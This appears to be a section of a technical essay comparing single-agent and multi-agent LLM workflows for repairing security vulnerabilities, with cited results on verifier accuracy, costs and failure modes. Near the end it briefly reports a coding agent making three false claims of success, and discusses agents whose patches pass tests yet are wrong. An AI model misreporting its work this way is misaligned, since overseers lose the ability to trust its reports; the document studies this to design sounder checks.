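In one task, the planner divided a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but did not mention that the caller's path had to stay inside a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the path to the folder without checking the result, the same mistake as in the shop's download function. The reviewer checked the code against the plan and approved it. A reviewer that takes its requirements from the same plan as the engineer can't notice what the plan omits. An independent specification would have given the reviewer something else to compare the code with.

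These counts do not measure how good the reviewers were. Bai and colleagues studied only faults that reached the final code, so their sample excludes any that a reviewer caught. Even if a reviewer caught nine in ten of the faults it saw, only the ones it missed could appear in the table.

Silent failures made up about 19 per cent of the roughly 600 runs with several roles and about 12 per cent of the roughly 450 runs with one agent. Part of the difference comes from extra material that some of the larger systems produce. ChatDev and MetaGPT, both modelled on a software company, wrote configuration files and other scaffolding that nobody had asked for, and these contained vulnerabilities. Adding roles can therefore create new places for faults. The systems also differ in many other respects, so the gap cannot be attributed to review.

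All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may plan and review better, and the results don't show which weaknesses came from the model and which from the designs.

### A workflow with a verifier against a single agent

A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology comes closer to isolating the reviewer's effect. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching*, ran several designs on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the same 230 vulnerabilities from the PatchEval benchmark. The agents received the repository and a description of the fault, but never saw the proof of concept or the unit tests used to judge the repairs.

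In the full workflow, an analyser diagnoses the fault, a fixer writes the patch and a verifier reviews it. If the verifier objects, the fixer gets one more attempt. In early trials, a verifier that had the analyser's full report tended to adopt the analyser's view of the fault, so Liu and Xie gave the verifier only a summary of findings and actions, without the reasoning.

| Design | Successful repairs | Average price per task |
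|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73 of 230 | $0.143 |
| Analyser and fixer | 76 of 230 | $0.177 |
| Analyser and fixer, with a deeper self-check | 73 of 230 | $0.181 |
| Analyser, fixer and verifier | 78 of 230 | $0.216 |

The full workflow repaired five more faults than the single agent and cost 51 per cent more. It succeeded on 12 tasks where the single agent failed, and failed on seven where the single agent succeeded. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in three, so the thesis does not establish that dividing the work produces more good patches.

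The verifier's effect is easier to isolate. Liu and Xie took the result without a verifier from the first patches of the full workflow's own run, so the two results differ only by the verifier and the second attempt, which together added two repairs. Asking the fixer to audit its own patch more deeply added none, although that result came from a separate run and could reflect chance.

The retry records can also be used to calculate how well the verifier would have filtered out bad patches, which Liu and Xie do not do. It objected to 46 of the 230 first attempts: 39 of the 154 that failed the hidden tests (25 per cent) and seven of the 76 that passed (9 per cent). If the pipeline had discarded every patch the verifier objected to, the share of remaining patches that passed would have risen from 33 to 37.5 per cent. The verifier may have been somewhat better than these figures suggest, because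 Liu and Xie found that some of the benchmark's tests were broken or accepted only one particular repair.

Its objections rarely led to a successful repair either. The fixer revised 39 failing patches, and three of them passed. One of the three concerned signed login tokens. The first patch set a default signing method, and the verifier flagged that an attacker could then forge tokens by using the server's public key as the secret. The revised patch would not run without an explicit choice of method.

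None of these four studies covers the newest models. Besides the models already named, Team Atlanta used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Other researchers have tested later models as fixers, including GPT-5.6 Sol in PatchBench and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1Password's test, but they didn't measure what a separate reviewer adds. Xiang and colleagues tested separate review with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but on programming problems rather than vulnerabilities.

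### What a better reviewer is worth

How much a reviewer improves the accepted patches depends on three numbers: the share of patches that are good (*g*), the share of good patches that the reviewer accepts (*a*) and the share of bad patches that it accepts (*b*). The share of accepted patches that are good is

*ga* ÷ (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

Suppose that 26 per cent of patches are good, as in 1Password's test of difficult vulnerabilities. The acceptance rates in the next table are illustrative, and nobody measured them. For every 100 patches:

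| Reviewer | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 74 | 26% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 50% of bad | 23.4 | 37 | 39% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 20% of bad | 23.4 | 14.8 | 61% |
| Accepts 60% of good and 5% of bad | 15.6 | 3.7 | 81% |

Reducing the false acceptances from 50 to 20 per cent makes most of the accepted patches good, though the number of good patches stays the same. A person who checks the accepted patches has to read 2.6 of them for each good one with the weaker reviewer, and 1.6 with the better one. Almost four in ten of the patches the better reviewer accepts are still bad, so it cannot replace the person.

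The strictest reviewer in the table has the lowest proportion of bad patches among those it accepts, but it also rejects ten of the 26 good ones. That suits a team with many candidate patches for each fault much better than a team with only one, where each false rejection leaves a vulnerability open for longer.

The verifier in the Chalmers thesis accepted 91 per cent of the good attempts and 75 per cent of the bad ones. At those rates, the share of good patches in this example would rise only from 26 to 30 per cent. The better rates in the table are therefore a goal, and a reviewer that only reads may not reach them.

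Improving the fixer can help as much as improving the reviewer. If 52 per cent of patches were good, 66 per cent of those accepted would be good, even with the reviewer that accepts half of the bad ones. The number of good patches would also double, which no reviewer can achieve by rejecting patches.

### What the division costs

The extra model calls are the easiest cost to count. In the thesis, the verifier and the second attempt raised the average price by 22 per cent, or about four cents per task. That is roughly $4.40 for each of the two additional repairs, far less than the price of an hour of an engineer's time. The price rises steeply on hard faults, where the agents exchange messages repeatedly. In the Java comparison, the multi-agent system made 42 or more calls on three of its 13 successful repairs.

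Delay depends only partly on the number of model calls. Xu and colleagues found that building the program, running its tests and setting up containers could take longer than the model's work, and the fixed workflow was often slower than designs that used many more tokens. The stages for a single finding must run in sequence, because a patch has to exist before it can be reviewed, but a pipeline can work on many findings at once, as Liu and Xie's does when it scans a whole repository. The delay therefore matters most when a developer requests a single fix and waits for it.

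A false rejection can lead the fixer to damage good code. In the thesis, the verifier objected to seven first patches that would have passed the tests. Six still passed after revision. The other had protected a database query, but the verifier pointed to a path on which unsafe data could return. The fixer moved the check and added broader filtering, and the revised patch failed.

Handing work from one agent to another also loses information. In Bai and colleagues' file-reading task, the planner did not write down that the path needed a limit, so the engineer never received that requirement. Passing on more text does not fully solve this, because the next agent then inherits the earlier one's mistakes. In one of Liu and Xie's tasks, a caller could slip an unauthorised operation into a request to create an application. The single agent's fix removed any such operation from the request. The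 workflow's fixer followed its analyser's diagnosis and added a permission check instead, which failed because the hidden test checked that the operation was gone.

A verifier that receives nothing from earlier stages avoids this inheritance but has to work out the fault again. The summary that Liu and Xie chose is a compromise, but they did not measure how the verifier's accuracy changed with the amount of information it received.

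### When a single agent with strong tests may suffice

A second agent may have little left to find when a fault is small and already has a working attack and good tests. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) tested repairs on web applications that language models had written in JavaScript, Python and PHP. A model described the fault and wrote a patch, which no separate agent reviewed. The workflow then ran functional tests and an exploit test, which attacks the application. If either check failed, the model tried again, for up to four rounds.

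Given one known vulnerability at a time, with its exploit test and the relevant files, GPT-5 repaired 17 of 20 in the first round and the other three by the third. GLM-5 repaired 18 in the first round and the last two in the second. Whole applications with several unknown faults were much harder. GPT-5 succeeded with the JavaScript application in one round and the Python one in three, but failed with the PHP one in all four rounds. The Python success is doubtful because the exploit tests ended in errors.

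Team Atlanta's results make the small repairs look less certain. Cheng scored each patch with the same kind of tests that had guided the model, so the study could not detect patches that passed the tests but were wrong. Team Atlanta's agents also received test results after each attempt, and at least a fifth of their passing patches were bad.

A single agent is therefore a reasonable choice when the following conditions hold:

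- the fault is confined to one place and has a reliable proof of concept
- existing tests cover what legitimate users do with the affected code
- a program outside the agent runs those tests from copies that the agent cannot change
- a person reads the diff, or the team can undo the change quickly and with little harm

The third condition is itself a form of separation, and it requires only a test run. It would have caught Claude Code's three false claims of success in the Java comparison.

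If the second condition fails, it is often better to pay a separate agent to write the missing test, such as the one with the parser's 64-byte message, than to pay for a second opinion on the finished diff. Sometimes nobody can write such a test, for example when the code lacks a rule about who may see which data and the team cannot run the system. Reading the code is then the only check left, and a fresh reviewer, who doesn't share the fixer's bias towards its own work, is worth the few cents it costs even if it catches only some of the bad patches.
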